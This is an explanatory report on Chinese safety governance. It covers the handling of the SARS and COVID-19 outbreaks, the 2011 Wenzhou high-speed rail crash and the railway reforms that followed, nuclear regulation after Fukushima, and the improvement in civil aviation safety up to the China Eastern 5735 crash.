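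China disclosed the second outbreak faster. The dismissals of April 20, 2003 came 155 days after the first known SARS case, while Zhong's announcement came only 20 days after Wuhan's first bulletin. However, officials had less time to contain the new virus because people could pass it on before they felt ill, which SARS patients rarely did. In both outbreaks, leaders acted after news reached them through channels that local officials did not control. In 2003 these were text messages, foreign cases and a retired surgeon's letter, and in 2020 they were a group chat, a patient in Thailand and a professor from Hong Kong.

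### After the lockdown

In February 2020 the Party replaced the leaders of Hubei and Wuhan and two senior health officials in the province. Li Wenliang caught the virus and died on February 7. Public anger was so great that the authorities withdrew his reprimand and declared him a martyr. In 2021 the government created a national disease control administration, but local centers still answered to local health commissions when Dali Yang described the system in 2024.

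A revised infectious disease law that took effect in September 2025 provides for rewards for timely reports and protects people whose reports turn out to be false alarms. This addresses the fear that kept doctors quiet, but a doctor in Li's position would still need a hospital director willing to rely on the law against the city's leaders.

*Legitimizing Postcrisis Policy Change* compares how China's leaders spoke about SARS, the 2008 Sichuan earthquake and the 2009 flu pandemic. Major reform followed when leaders admitted that existing arrangements had failed and proposed specific changes. After SARS, they dismissed a minister and rebuilt the reporting system. After the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, officials came to describe the virus as sudden and unforeseeable and the campaign against it as a success.

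## High-speed rail and the 2011 Wenzhou collision

Railway officials had much less time to contain bad news in 2011 than health officials had in Guangdong or Wuhan. At 8:30 p.m. on July 23, a high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, in Zhejiang province, and 40 people died. Pictures of the wreck soon spread on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. The government slowed its trains, temporarily stopped approving new lines, publicly blamed a former minister, and abolished his ministry in 2013. No crash on the high-speed network since then is known to have killed a passenger.

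### "Build more and faster"

Liu Zhijun became railway minister in 2003. His slogan was "build more and faster", according to El Periódico Mediterráneo's *China suspendió proyectos, anunció inspecciones y rebajó la velocidad de los trenes* (2026). The country needed more track because railways had lagged behind economic growth since 1978. In 2004 the State Council approved 12,000 kilometers of fast passenger lines by 2020, and in 2008 it raised the target to 16,000. China had more than 8,500 kilometers by 2011 and about 19,000 by the end of 2015, which exceeded the 2020 target.

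Two of the best-known lines opened just before political dates. Trains between Beijing and Tianjin began running at 350 kilometers an hour on August 1, 2008, a week before the Olympics. The Beijing–Shanghai line opened ahead of its original schedule on June 30, 2011, the day before the Party's ninetieth anniversary. Thunderstorms and equipment faults stopped its trains several times in the first two weeks. The line through Wenzhou opened on September 28, 2009, three days before the sixtieth anniversary of the People's Republic, though the timing may be a coincidence. Investigators later faulted Liu for compressing the line's construction schedule, but accounts of their findings do not mention the holiday.

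The Ministry of Railways both operated and regulated the railway. It wrote the technical standards, supervised new signaling equipment, and controlled the 18 regional bureaus that ran the trains, so an inspector who delayed a line would have been delaying his own minister's project.

In February 2011 the Party removed Liu on suspicion of corruption. His successor, Sheng Guangzu, soon announced that the fastest trains would slow from 350 to 300 kilometers an hour that summer, so the government had begun scaling back before the crash.

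### From the lightning to the collision

Many railways detect trains by running a weak current through each section of track. A train's wheels short the circuit, and the equipment marks the section as occupied. Fail-safe equipment treats any loss of information as an occupied track, so a broken part stops trains. When the LKD2-T1 control unit at Wenzhou South station lost this information, it treated the track as clear.

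Li, Tang and colleagues reconstruct the evening from the official investigation in *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents*. Severe lightning between 7:27 and 7:34 p.m. damaged track circuits and blew a fuse in the unit, which then showed one section as clear whether or not a train was on it. According to Railway Gazette, station technician Zang Kai noticed three faulty signals but missed a fourth, which was falsely showing green.

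Two late trains, D3115 and D301, stopped at Yongjia, the previous station. Zhang Hua, the dispatcher in Shanghai, sent D3115 on first and told its driver, He Li, to proceed by sight at under 20 kilometers an hour if he met red lights. A damaged circuit then triggered the train's automatic protection system and stopped it. He Li spent more than seven minutes trying to override the system. The driver called the dispatcher six times, and the station operator called the driver three times, but none of the calls connected.

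D3115 had meanwhile disappeared from the dispatcher's display. Zhang Hua cleared D301 to leave Yongjia as normal and did not tell its driver, Pan Yiheng, about the faults ahead. D301's automatic protection relied on the same faulty equipment and gave no warning. At 8:29 He Li got D3115 moving, and it reappeared on the display when it entered a section with working circuits. Staff radioed Pan, but less than a minute later D301 hit D3115 at 99 kilometers an hour. Four carriages fell off the viaduct. Pan, who had braked, was among the dead, and officially 172 people were injured.

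A single unit had disabled both the dispatcher's display and the following train's protection. Li and colleagues report that this type of unit is rated SIL 4, the highest safety grade, which allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours (about 11,400 years) of continuous running. The line had been open for less than two years.

Zhang Hua was working a 12-hour shift. Between sending off the two trains, he handled eight others in a storm with up to 50 lightning strikes a minute. Li and colleagues think he trusted the equipment to fail safely. They also say the official investigators missed a flaw in the emergency rules, which put D3115's driver under both the dispatcher and the station operator.

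### The buried carriage

The ministry had the line ready to reopen by 7 p.m. on July 24, less than 23 hours after the crash. By then officials had called off the search for survivors, and excavators had broken up wrecked carriages and pushed the front car of D301 into a pit. About 21 hours after the crash, workers clearing the wreckage found a two-year-old girl, Xiang Weiyi, alive.

At a press conference, the ministry's spokesman, Wang Yongping, said that burying the wreckage had made room for the rescue. "Whether or not you believe it, I believe it," he told reporters, who gasped. His explanation had some support. Zhengzhou Evening News (2011) quoted an unnamed railway employee who said that heavy equipment could not fit under the viaduct, and that crews had also buried wreckage after a 2008 collision in Shandong province, though only after investigators had finished collecting evidence.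 The ministry also gave a different reason, that the trains contained valuable technology that someone might steal. After the outcry, crews dug up the front car and trucked it away on the night of July 26. They would not say where they were going, so reporters followed them to a train depot, according to Zhengzhou Daily (2011).

Propaganda officials told the media not to question the official account and to promote stories of love in the face of tragedy. Many journalists ignored them. Qiu Qiming, a news anchor on state television, asked on air whether people still wanted this speed if nobody could be safe, and said, "China, please slow down." On July 29, after almost a week of coverage, a second order banned all reporting on the crash except positive news and official statements. One Beijing newspaper scrapped nine pages, but the next day the weekly *Economic Observer* printed eight pages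 on the crash.

The attention also helped the victims' families. Officials first reached tentative agreements to pay 500,000 yuan per death under railway rules. After further talks with relatives, they applied general liability law instead and raised the payment to 915,000 yuan. Wenzhou's lawyers' association had told its members not to take the families' cases, and the city's judicial bureau later apologized for the instruction.

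### Fifty-four officials

The government had promised a report by September. It missed that date and the legal deadline of November 20, and state media criticized the delay, according to Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011). The report appeared on December 28 and ran to about 50 pages, with technical diagrams, names and penalties.

Investigators found that the institute that designed the LKD2-T1 had never set up a formal development team for it or tested it comprehensively. According to the journalist Han's summary of the findings, the ministry then let Wenzhou South install the unit before it had been tested enough. Investigators also blamed Liu for raising the line's operating speed and compressing its construction schedule, which cut short safety inspections, and for leaving offices with overlapping responsibility for safety. They criticized the ministry's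 rescue work and its slow release of information.

The Wenzhou investigators blamed Liu, the minister who had set the pace of expansion, whereas the investigators of the 1960 Laobaidong explosion blamed mine managers and left out the production targets. The government risked little by blaming Liu, because he was already in custody. *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (Xin 2011) reported that penalties for him and Zhang Shuguang, a former deputy chief engineer, had to wait for their corruption cases. Ma Cheng, who ran the signaling company, had died of a heart attack in August. Liu later received a death sentence for corruption and abuse of power, not for the crash, and the courts commuted it to life imprisonment. None of the 54 officials held responsible ranked above the ministry, although the State Council had approved the expansion and also commissioned the investigation. Radio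 Free Asia's *Anger Over Crash Report* said that many Chinese internet users thought the government was still evading responsibility.

Railway Gazette noticed that the report discussed whether rapid construction had contributed to faults in the safety systems, but not whether engineers had found similar faults elsewhere. The space industry's zeroing rules would have required a check for similar faults, which railway engineers may have done privately.

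### Slower trains and a separate regulator

In August 2011 the government stopped approving new high-speed lines, much as it had paused approvals for nuclear plants in March. It also ordered safety inspections, cut the last 350-kilometer-an-hour services to 300 and slowed many 250-kilometer-an-hour trains to 200. Speed had not caused the crash, since neither train had been going faster than 99 kilometers an hour. Slower trains do give drivers and equipment more margin, because braking distance rises roughly with the square of speed. Going from 250 to 200 shortens it by about 36 percent:

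1 − (200/250)² = 0.36

Financial problems also slowed construction. In *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?*, Yang and Cao (2012) wrote that the railway ministry was struggling to pay its debts and that the government had admitted expanding the network too quickly. They nevertheless predicted, correctly, that the crash would have little effect on the overall plan.

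*Application of CAST and STPA to railroad safety in China*, Dong's 2012 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that the Ministry of Railways had no clear policy for trading off performance against safety, and recommended a professional train safety authority. In March 2013 the government abolished the ministry, giving its regulatory work to a new National Railway Administration under the transport ministry and its trains to a state company. The separation was incomplete. The regulator's first head, Lu Dongfu, had been a deputy railway minister, and the crash investigators had faulted him. In 2016 he left to run the company he had been regulating.

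In September 2017, after six years of reduced speeds, trains on the Beijing–Shanghai line returned to 350 kilometers an hour with the introduction of a new Chinese model.

### The record since 2011

At the end of 2025 China had 50,400 kilometers of high-speed line, more than the rest of the world combined. High-speed trains carry over two billion passengers a year. The national railway as a whole carried 4.26 billion in 2025, according to *High-speed rail's rapid rise rolls on* in People's Daily.

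The improvement in safety since the crash is unlikely to be luck. If the network grew steadily from nothing at the start of 2008 to 8,500 kilometers at the time of the crash, it had accumulated about 15,000 kilometer-years of operation, with one deadly collision. From then until the end of 2025, it accumulated roughly 425,000 more. At the old rate, there would have been about 28 more such collisions. One crash is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but even if the true rate had been only a tenth as high, the chance of having none since would be about 6 percent.

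China's record is not perfect, since a train driver died in 2022 when his high-speed train derailed in Guizhou, but it compares well with Europe's. A 1998 high-speed derailment in Germany killed 101 people. Spain, whose high-speed network is the second largest at about 4,000 kilometers, lost 78 people in a 2013 derailment. In October 2026 another 69 died at Urda, south of Madrid, when a train hit a stationary one from behind. ABC Color's *De tragedia en 2011 a los robots* (2026) reports that, as at Wenzhou, a safety system had broken down and someone had then authorized a train to proceed, though investigators have not yet settled the cause. Japan remains the best example, with no fatal crash on its bullet train lines since they opened in 1964.

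Railway workers have fared worse than passengers. In 2021, a train killed nine workers on the track in Gansu province. In November 2025, a train testing earthquake-detection equipment killed 11 more at a station in the southwestern city of Kunming, as Avaz's *Voz udario grupu željezničkih radnika u Kini, 11 poginulih* reported.

### Why this crash led to reform

A deadlier collision three years earlier had not been enough on its own to slow the program. On April 28, 2008, a speeding passenger train derailed near Zibo, in Shandong, and another train hit it. The accident killed 72 people and injured 416. Liu stayed in office for almost three more years, and the network kept growing quickly.

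By 2011, people could use Weibo, which launched in 2009, to see the excavators at work before officials had agreed on an explanation. The trains at Wenzhou belonged to a prestige project that China hoped to export, and many of the passengers came from the urban middle class, whom officials find harder to ignore than villagers living under a rocket's flight path. Passengers also had some of the power that foreign insurers had over Chinese rockets in 1996, because they could stay away. Ridership fell, and on August 16 the ministry cut high-speed fares by 5 percent to win them back.

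The ministry's weakness probably mattered most. Liu had already lost his post, and the ministry was deep in debt. His successor had no reason to defend Liu's schedule and had already begun to slow the trains. Other leaders could blame a disgraced man without admitting that the program itself was a mistake. If the crash had happened in 2009, with Liu in charge and the government eager to spend on railways, the ministry might well have handled it as it had handled the Zibo collision. Nobody can test this, and the debt might have forced a reorganization without any crash.

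The railway's next danger may be a less visible one, inadequate maintenance. Lu Dadao, a geographer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warns that the network is entering a period of large-scale maintenance with no clear source of funding. Some of the piers that carry elevated track could deform over time. The state operator now uses robots to inspect trains and drones to watch for rockfalls. But it owed about $870 billion at the end of 2024, and repairs do not count toward its target of 60,000 kilometers of high-speed line by 2030.

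## Nuclear power before and after the 2011 approval pause

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and five days later China's State Council suspended approvals of new reactors. The nuclear industry slowed down because of a disaster abroad, without any failure at a Chinese reactor, while the rocket industry, the health system and the railway all reformed after disasters of their own. After the Wenzhou train crash, four months after the suspension, Tu's *A Warning for China's Nuclear Sector* (2011) urged China's leaders to re-examine the risks of their nuclear power targets.

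### Targets that kept rising

The ministry that had built China's nuclear weapons was slow to turn to electricity, and work on the country's first commercial reactor began only in 1985. In November 2007, when China had about 7 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity, the State Council approved a plan to reach 40 GW by 2020. One gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor. Four months later, the state planning commission suggested that the total might exceed 60 GW (Zhou 2010, *Why is China Going Nuclear?*). By 2010 some officials expected 80 GW (Froggatt and Tuffield 2012, *Chinese Nuclear Power Development at Home and Abroad*). The day after China suspended approvals for new plants in 2011, *Approvals halted for new nuclear plants* (Liu 2011) gave the goal as 86 GW.

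Much of the pressure to build quickly came from companies and provinces that wanted reactors, rather than from the official target. The target had become a minimum, as with steel in 1958. China was on course to reach 40 GW in 2015, five years early, according to *China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards and moderate the pace of* its nuclear program, by the American environmental group NRDC. Lan (2012) reported in *China to resume construction of nuclear plants* that energy officials spoke of as many as 40 projects between 2011 and 2015, and that at least seven inland provinces had applied to host plants.

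### Warnings from inside the government

In 2009 Li Ganjie, head of the regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), said publicly that "over-rapid expansions" could threaten the quality of construction and the safe operation of plants. Electricity Forum's *Rapid reactor expansion raises safety concerns* quotes his speech and describes a corruption scandal that had reached the top of the industry. China then had 11 reactors and was starting work on up to ten more a year. *Nuclear Power Expansion in China Stirs Concerns* (Bradsher, 2009) reports that China had asked for foreign help to train inspectors. Li's frankness did not hurt his career. He ran the regulator until 2016 and joined the Politburo in 2022. The hydrologist who objected to the Henan dams, by contrast, lost his post twice.

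In January 2011, two months before Fukushima, the State Council's Research Office published a more detailed warning. It advised the government to limit nuclear capacity in 2020 to 70 GW in operation and 30 GW under construction. World Nuclear News' *Maintain nuclear perspective, China told* summarizes its reasons. Chinese suppliers kept having quality problems with parts for the AP1000, a new American design, so companies were ordering older "Generation II" reactors instead. The Research Office counted 57 of these on the books, and many would still be running in the 2070s. New staff could learn the technical work in four to eight years, but "safety culture takes longer".

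The regulator had about 1,000 staff and paid less than the industry. The Research Office estimated that most countries employ 30 to 40 regulatory staff per reactor. At that rate, China's 13 operating reactors would need at most 520 staff, but adding the 25 under construction would raise the need to as many as 1,520, and a fleet of 100 would need 3,000 to 4,000. The office wanted the staff to more than quadruple by 2020. It also wrote that the regulator's independence was "not enough".

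The choice of design mattered because a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. Generation II plants generally need electric pumps to remove it, while the AP1000, a Generation III design, can cool itself for three days with water that falls from a tank above the reactor. Froggatt and Tuffield quote Tang Zede, of the state company that was importing the AP1000, as claiming that the main Chinese Generation II design, the CPR-1000, could not meet even China's own 2004 safety standards. An American diplomatic cable of 2008 called the CPR-1000 a copy of 1960s technology. Both sources had an interest in selling the AP1000, and the cable was titled "Effective Nuclear Advocacy in China". But the Research Office, which had no such interest, also wanted fewer Generation II reactors.

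### Four orders and nine months of inspections

At Fukushima the tsunami flooded the emergency generators, the cooling pumps stopped and three reactor cores melted. On March 16 the State Council, under Premier Wen Jiabao, issued four orders, listed in the People's Republic of China's *National Report* (2012) to an international nuclear safety meeting. Officials were to inspect every nuclear facility at once and tighten the management of operating plants. They were to check plants under construction against the most advanced standards and halt any that fell short. They were also to approve no new projects until the government had adopted a nuclear safety plan.

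The 25 reactors already under construction went ahead. Busby (2011), in *Time for a Safety Check*, called the suspension merely a "strategic pause" in the expansion. Still, companies did not start building any new reactors in 2011, after starting ten in 2010.

Inspectors examined 41 reactors between March and December 2011. Operators first inspected their own plants, and design institutes compared each design with the regulations. The regulator's technical staff then questioned the operators, and teams visited every site. They assessed each plant against the rules in force when it got its license, the current Chinese rules and the latest international standards. The inspections covered floods, earthquakes, fire and a total loss of power, among other topics.

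The inspectors concluded that existing plants met the rules they had been licensed under and "basically" met the current ones. They ordered operators to seal doors and cable openings against water, buy mobile generators and pumps, and raise the sea walls at some plants. Operators had to complete the most urgent work by the end of 2012 and the rest by 2013 or 2015.

These were sensible lessons from Fukushima, and engineers could apply them quickly. The inspection was a weaker check on the regulators, partly because the National Energy Administration, which was responsible for developing nuclear power, helped to run it. The government's report also described the NNSA's supervision as "independent and effective", little more than a year after the Research Office had said the NNSA was not independent.

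Before the public could read their report, inspectors told reporters that they had found no major violations, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *China responds to Fukushima* (2012). In February 2012 the State Council withheld approval of both the inspection report and the draft safety plan and asked for changes, according to the Belfer Center's *China's Nuclear Energy Industry One Year After Fukushima*. In June the regulator published both drafts for public comment.

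### The terms of the restart

On October 24, 2012, two weeks before the Party congress that replaced him, Wen announced that approvals would resume. According to World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy*, the government would approve only a "small number" of projects a year until 2015, all on the coast, and every new reactor had to meet Generation III standards. Companies had been planning more than 50 additional CPR-1000s. Three inland sites, each meant for four AP1000s, had to wait.

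An accident at a nuclear plant on a river could contaminate water and farmland for a vast population. In 2015 He Zuoxiu, a physicist who had worked on the bomb program, called the government's plans for rapid expansion "insane" and thought the inland plants especially risky, according to the Guardian's *China warned over 'insane' plans for new nuclear power plants* (2015). The government has so far kept new plants on the coast, although its original ban on inland plants ran only to 2015. All eight reactors it approved in July 2026 are in coastal provinces, according to Caixin's *Beijing Clears Eight New Reactors as China Accelerates Nuclear Buildout* (2026).

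The formal freeze lasted 19 months, but the slowdown lasted much longer. In December 2014, officials were still announcing their readiness to resume approvals (Isles, 2014, *China to resume new coastal nuclear plants*), and the government approved two units the following March. After approving eight in 2015, it approved none from 2016 to 2018. Demand for electricity had slowed, and the first Generation III reactors were running years late. Sanmen 1, the world's first AP1000, took more than nine years to build, partly because engineers had to redesign its coolant pumps after testing revealed a fault. It began supplying power in 2018.

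### A regulator inside a ministry

The NNSA is part of the environment ministry, separate from the agencies that plan and promote nuclear power, and its regional inspection offices report to Beijing. That gives it an advantage over the local safety bureaus and disease control centers, whose budgets or superiors are local. After Fukushima, the ministry expanded its single nuclear safety department into three divisions, and the government gave the NNSA more staff and money.

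The nuclear safety regulator's head is a vice-minister, the same rank as the head of China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), one of the largest companies he regulates. NRDC recommended an independent commission directly under the State Council or the legislature, with its own budget and power over appointments. The Research Office had proposed something similar, but the government adopted neither proposal. The regulator can delay a plant, but leaders who want the plant can overrule it. The IAEA panel on Chernobyl had called for regulators to be protected from being overruled in this way.

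For most of the industry's history, including the building boom of 2008 to 2010, the regulator also had no dedicated nuclear safety law. It relied on State Council regulations from 1986 and a 2003 law on radioactive pollution. Officials had begun drafting a general Atomic Energy Law in 1984, but the agencies involved could not agree on who would control what. After Fukushima, legislators separated safety from that dispute and passed a Nuclear Safety Law in September 2017. It makes operators responsible for safety and requires them and the regulator to publish safety information. The Atomic Energy Law did not pass until 2025.

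### A clean record and its limits

By the end of 2020, Chinese plants had operated for 407 reactor-years without an event above level 2 on the International Nuclear Event Scale. The scale runs up to 7, the level of Chernobyl and Fukushima. In 2012 the government had claimed that no event had reached even level 2.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because nuclear disasters are rare everywhere. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 years and had three famous accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the expected number in 407 reactor-years is

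3 × 407 / 14,500 ≈ 0.08

An industry no safer than the world average would therefore have had about a 92 percent chance of avoiding such an accident. The record does show that China has not done dramatically worse than other countries, as some critics in 2010 feared it would.

Plant performance indicators are more sensitive because they register small problems. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an industry body, combines measures such as unplanned shutdowns, leaking fuel and radiation doses to staff into a 100-point index. In 2012 the Chinese government already said its plants ranked near the top of WANO's rankings. In January 2022, CNNC expected 19 of its two dozen or so reactors to get full marks, according to China Daily's *19 CNNC nuclear power units anticipated to achieve full marks on WANO* (2022). Operators supply the data, and the index largely measures how smoothly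 plants run from day to day, so it would not reveal a sea wall that was too low.

The public learns much less about individual problems. On June 14, 2021, CNN reported that Framatome, the French company that had designed the reactors at the Taishan plant in Guangdong, had warned the American government of an "imminent radiological threat" there and wanted permission to use American expertise. Gas from damaged fuel had built up in the cooling water of unit 1, and Framatome claimed that the Chinese regulator was raising the permitted radiation levels outside the plant to keep it running.

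Two days later the NNSA denied this. It said that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods had damaged casings, that nothing had leaked outside and that it had only reviewed a limit on gas in the coolant. The event seems to have been minor, since reactors elsewhere often run with a few leaking rods. But on July 22 EDF, the French state utility that owns 30 percent of the plant, said it would have shut such a reactor down in France. The Chinese operator stopped the reactor on July 30 and did not restart it for about a year.

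Foreigners had the technical knowledge and standing to press the question, as the rocket insurers did in 1996. Chinese companies now design and own most new reactors, so a similar problem in a Hualong One, the main Chinese Generation III design, might never be reported in a foreign newspaper.

### Review by other operators

Operators set up WANO in 1989, after Chernobyl showed them that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. In a peer review, experienced staff from other companies, many of them foreign, spend a few weeks at a plant. They watch shifts at work, compare what they see with the best practice they know and discuss weaknesses with the managers. WANO grades the plant but keeps the grade and the report confidential. Between 2016 and 2018, WANO carried out 29 peer reviews in China and the IAEA three.

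WANO's reviews are confidential, so a shift supervisor can admit a bad habit without reading about it in the press. Managers still have a reason to care about the grade, because the heads of other companies will know it. But WANO can't close a plant, and nearby residents can't find out whether theirs did badly. China relies mostly on WANO's reviews, which outsiders can't check, whereas the IAEA publishes many of its own.

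The Qinshan plant, south of Shanghai, has China's first domestically designed power reactor. In 1998 engineers found damage inside the reactor vessel, and the unit stayed shut for about 14 months. Other members of WANO then helped the plant improve how it ran. Two decades later, reactors at the neighboring Qinshan II plant joined WANO's first worldwide trial of closer performance monitoring between reviews, which ran from December 2020 to April 2022. This account comes from the Chinese operator, in WANO's *Pursue Excellence and Exceed Limits for a Brighter Future*, and it stresses success, but an operator with much to hide would be unlikely to volunteer for more monitoring.

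### Ten reactors a year again

China no longer keeps to the lower pace of 2012. *China Approves Eight New Nuclear Reactors Worth USD24 Billion* (Lin, 2026) reports that the State Council has approved 49 reactors since 2022, including eight in July 2026. That is about ten a year, the rate at which companies were starting reactors when Li Ganjie warned of over-rapid expansion.

The industry now has far more experience to support that rate. In January 2011 China had 25 reactors under construction and 13 in operation, or nearly two being built for each one running. It now has 36 under construction and 60 in operation, according to Global Times' *China's installed nuclear power capacity hits 125mln kilowatts, ranking first globally*, or 0.6 for each one running. The article's headline figure of 125 GW apparently includes reactors that are unfinished or only approved. Operating capacity was 62.5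 GW at the end of 2025.

The government has also repeatedly missed its nuclear targets since the pause. The IAEA (2018) recorded the 2020 target, and Power Magazine's *Chinese Government Approves Eight New Nuclear Units as Major Reactor Buildout Continues* reports the later ones.

| Target date | Goal for capacity in operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 58 GW, with over 30 GW more under construction | About 51 GW, with 11 units under construction in mid-2020 |
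| 2025 | 70 GW | 62.5 GW |
| 2030 | 110 GW | Pending |

Nobody appears to have rushed reactors into service to close these gaps, which is probably the best evidence that the nuclear industry treats political targets differently than the steel ministry did in 1958. But slow approvals explain much of the shortfall, and they left managers with few nearly finished reactors to rush.

It will be harder to miss the 2030 target without attracting attention, because state media also expect China to pass the United States and lead the world in operating capacity by then. The 36 reactors under construction would bring the total to about 106 GW if all of them were finished in time. Yicai's *China Takes Steps to Speed Up Third-Generation Nuclear Power Rollout* reports that CNNC and the designers of an updated Hualong One want to cap construction at 54 months, more than a year less than the roughly five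 and a half years the first Hualong One took. One supplier says it can deliver equipment in just over 40 months instead of nearly 50. Even at 54 months, a reactor started after June 2026 would not be ready by the end of 2030. Construction of Haiyang 5, in Shandong, began on October 31, 2026, a year and a half after its approval.

Faster construction need not lower quality. Crews who repeat one design get better at it, and the two main nuclear companies are adopting common standards, which should help them share lessons. But repeating a design also repeats its faults. China has approved or completed 47 Hualong One units, so a hidden fault in one type of weld or valve could exist in dozens of reactors. In France, inspectors found corrosion cracks in one reactor's pipes in 2021, and the utility had to shut about a dozen reactors to check their pipes.

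In January 2011 the regulator had about 26 staff for every reactor running or under construction, a ratio the Research Office already considered too low. Keeping that ratio today would take about 2,500 people. When the State Council approved the July 2026 reactors, it called for stronger supervision across the whole supply chain to ensure "absolute safety", according to World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors*. The State Council would face a harder decision if inspectors found a shared fault in 2029, with a dozen reactors due to open before the target date and no accident abroad to justify another pause.

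## Civil aviation's recovery and the China Eastern 5735 investigation

Chinese airlines fly so often that their safety record is more informative than that of the country's reactors, which have run for too few years for a clean record to prove much. In the early 1990s, the airlines were among the most dangerous in the world. By February 19, 2022, they had flown 100 million hours over 137 months without a major accident, which the South China Morning Post reported as a world record. Thirty days later, China Eastern flight 5735 dived into a hillside in the southern region of Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), the regulator, has not published the cause.

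### Growing too fast to fly safely

Four serious accidents killed 276 people in 1992, according to China Economic Review, in a year when Chinese airlines carried 29 million passengers. At that rate, the roughly 660 million passengers of 2019 would have suffered about 6,300 deaths in a single year:

276 / 29 million × 660 million ≈ 6,300

The economist Zhang calculated that air traffic had grown by an average of 20 percent a year since 1980, 4.3 times the world average. At that rate, traffic doubles in under four years, so an airline needs about half its crews for flights added in that time. According to Facts and Details' *Air Accidents and Safety Concerns in China*, there were 17 near-accidents in the first half of 1994, which officials blamed on growth and deregulation. That June, a Soviet-built Tu-154 broke up near Xi'an, killing all 160 people on board, because mechanics had swapped two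 connections in its autopilot.

No political deadline for expanding air travel is on record. The CAAC's head, Jiang Zhuping, did aim to bring safety and service up to international standards within five years, but he missed that target. A Boeing 737 crashed in a thunderstorm at Shenzhen in 1997, killing 35 people. In April 2002 an Air China Boeing 767 hit a mountain near Busan, South Korea, killing 129. According to an article posted on Wenxuecity, a Chinese-language website, the first officer had made only two previous flights as a 767 copilot and was too focused on the weather to warn the captain in time. A few weeks later a China Northern jet crashed off the port of Dalian, killing 112.

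Fatal airliner crashes are hard to hide, so the 100 million flight hours without a major accident before 2022 are good evidence that flying in China had become safer. If the true rate had been one major accident every 33 million hours, the chance of having none in that time would have been about 5 percent.

### Seven changes

The CAAC once ran the airlines it regulated, as the railway ministry ran its trains until 2013. It began splitting them off in the late 1980s, a civil aviation law took effect in 1996, and in 2002 the CAAC gave up its ownership of the big carriers. After that, grounding a plane no longer cost the inspector's own agency money. The carriers still belonged to the state, however, and senior people moved between them and the regulator. Liu Shaoyong, a former deputy head of the CAAC, ran China Eastern until 2022. *China Eastern Airlines ex-chair gets 14 years for bribery*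 (ch-aviation, 2026) reports that a court sentenced him on November 3, 2026. No public information connects his case to the crash.

The regulator also used its powers to limit growth. In 2007, for example, it stopped accepting applications for new airlines until 2010, even though the Beijing Olympics were approaching. Traffic still grew at about twice the world average, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Civil Aviation Administration of China Recognized for Safety Efforts* (2009), but this was well below the earlier 4.3 times.

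Airlines replaced Soviet aircraft with new Boeings and Airbuses. A second Tu-154 crashed in 1999, killing 61 people, and Chinese carriers soon withdrew the type. Newer planes have better warning systems and fewer worn parts, but these could not make up for an inexperienced crew, as in the 767 crash at Busan.

Foreigners had been helping to improve Chinese aviation safety since the mid-1990s. Boeing and Airbus wanted to sell more planes, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted Chinese carriers that flew to the United States to be safe. According to the NYU Marron Institute, they trained pilots, controllers and operations staff for free and worked with Chinese regulators to rewrite the aviation rule book. They gave advice cautiously to avoid offending officials.

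Auditors then checked whether airlines followed the rules. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, started a safety audit in 2003 and later made passing it a condition of membership. Auditors compare an airline's manuals and daily practice with a common list of standards, and the airline must correct any problems they find. Airlines use the results when deciding whether to sell seats on a partner's flights. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, separately audits governments' oversight of their airlines.

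Airlines can't learn enough from accidents alone because they are so rare, so they also need to know about near misses. They check recorder data from ordinary flights for hard landings, fast approaches and similar lapses. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) contrasted two ways of using these data in China. Under the punitive approach, middle managers could fine or suspend a crew and name them in a notice to all the airline's pilots. Shanghai Airlines instead offered a bargain to crews that reported an event within 48 hours.

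| Recorded event, mildest first | What Shanghai Airlines did | What the crew gained by reporting in time |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | Only tracked the trend | No further action, if the data confirmed the report and the event did not recur within 12 months |
| Moderate | Counseled the crew | Middle managers did not learn their names |
| Serious | Disciplined the crew | The notice to other pilots left out their names, unless the event recurred |
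| Severe | Suspended, retrained and named the crew, and sometimes fined them | Nothing |

A pilot had little reason to hide a hard landing, because the flight recorder would reveal it anyway and failing to report it made the punishment worse. The officials Edin interviewed in the 1990s had reason to hide protests, because reporting one could wipe out a year's credit and no recorder would reveal it. In 2004 China set up a confidential system for voluntary reports, modeled on the American one. IATA pools airlines' incident data after removing the airlines' names.

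After the two crashes of 2002, the leadership promoted Yang Yuanyuan, a 51-year-old deputy head of the CAAC with good contacts in the American industry, to run the agency. According to the article on Wenxuecity, he had to show that China could meet world safety standards or face another shake-up. Political pressure had pushed steel officials to exaggerate their output figures, but Yang's bosses judged him on crashes, which he could not easily conceal.

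### Beijing or Boeing

The scholars Ding and Li would give much of the credit to groups like IATA, which they call reputation collectives. Members of such a group help weak performers because one firm's accident damages all of them. The day after flight 5735 crashed, airlines canceled about 74 percent of the flights scheduled in China, not just China Eastern's, although the pandemic had already emptied many of them. The political scientist John Yasuda, who has compared Chinese regulators, argues that they gain authority when rival agencies do not compete for their jurisdiction and their industry has deep connections to the rest of the world.

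The timing supports a combination of both explanations. Foreign experts had been training Chinese crews for several years before 2002, so their help alone was not enough. The safest years came after Beijing had separated the airlines from their regulator and told a new director that his job depended on preventing crashes. But he could copy methods that already worked elsewhere, and he had a commercial reason to do so, because an airline that foreigners considered dangerous could lose routes and partners.

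Chinese coal mines became much safer without a foreign association, so outside pressure is not always necessary. It seems mainly to have helped aviation improve faster and measure its safety well. Yang's mandate was itself partly international, since he had to meet world standards, and separating its effects from those of outside pressure more precisely would require comparison with a Chinese airline industry that had developed in isolation.

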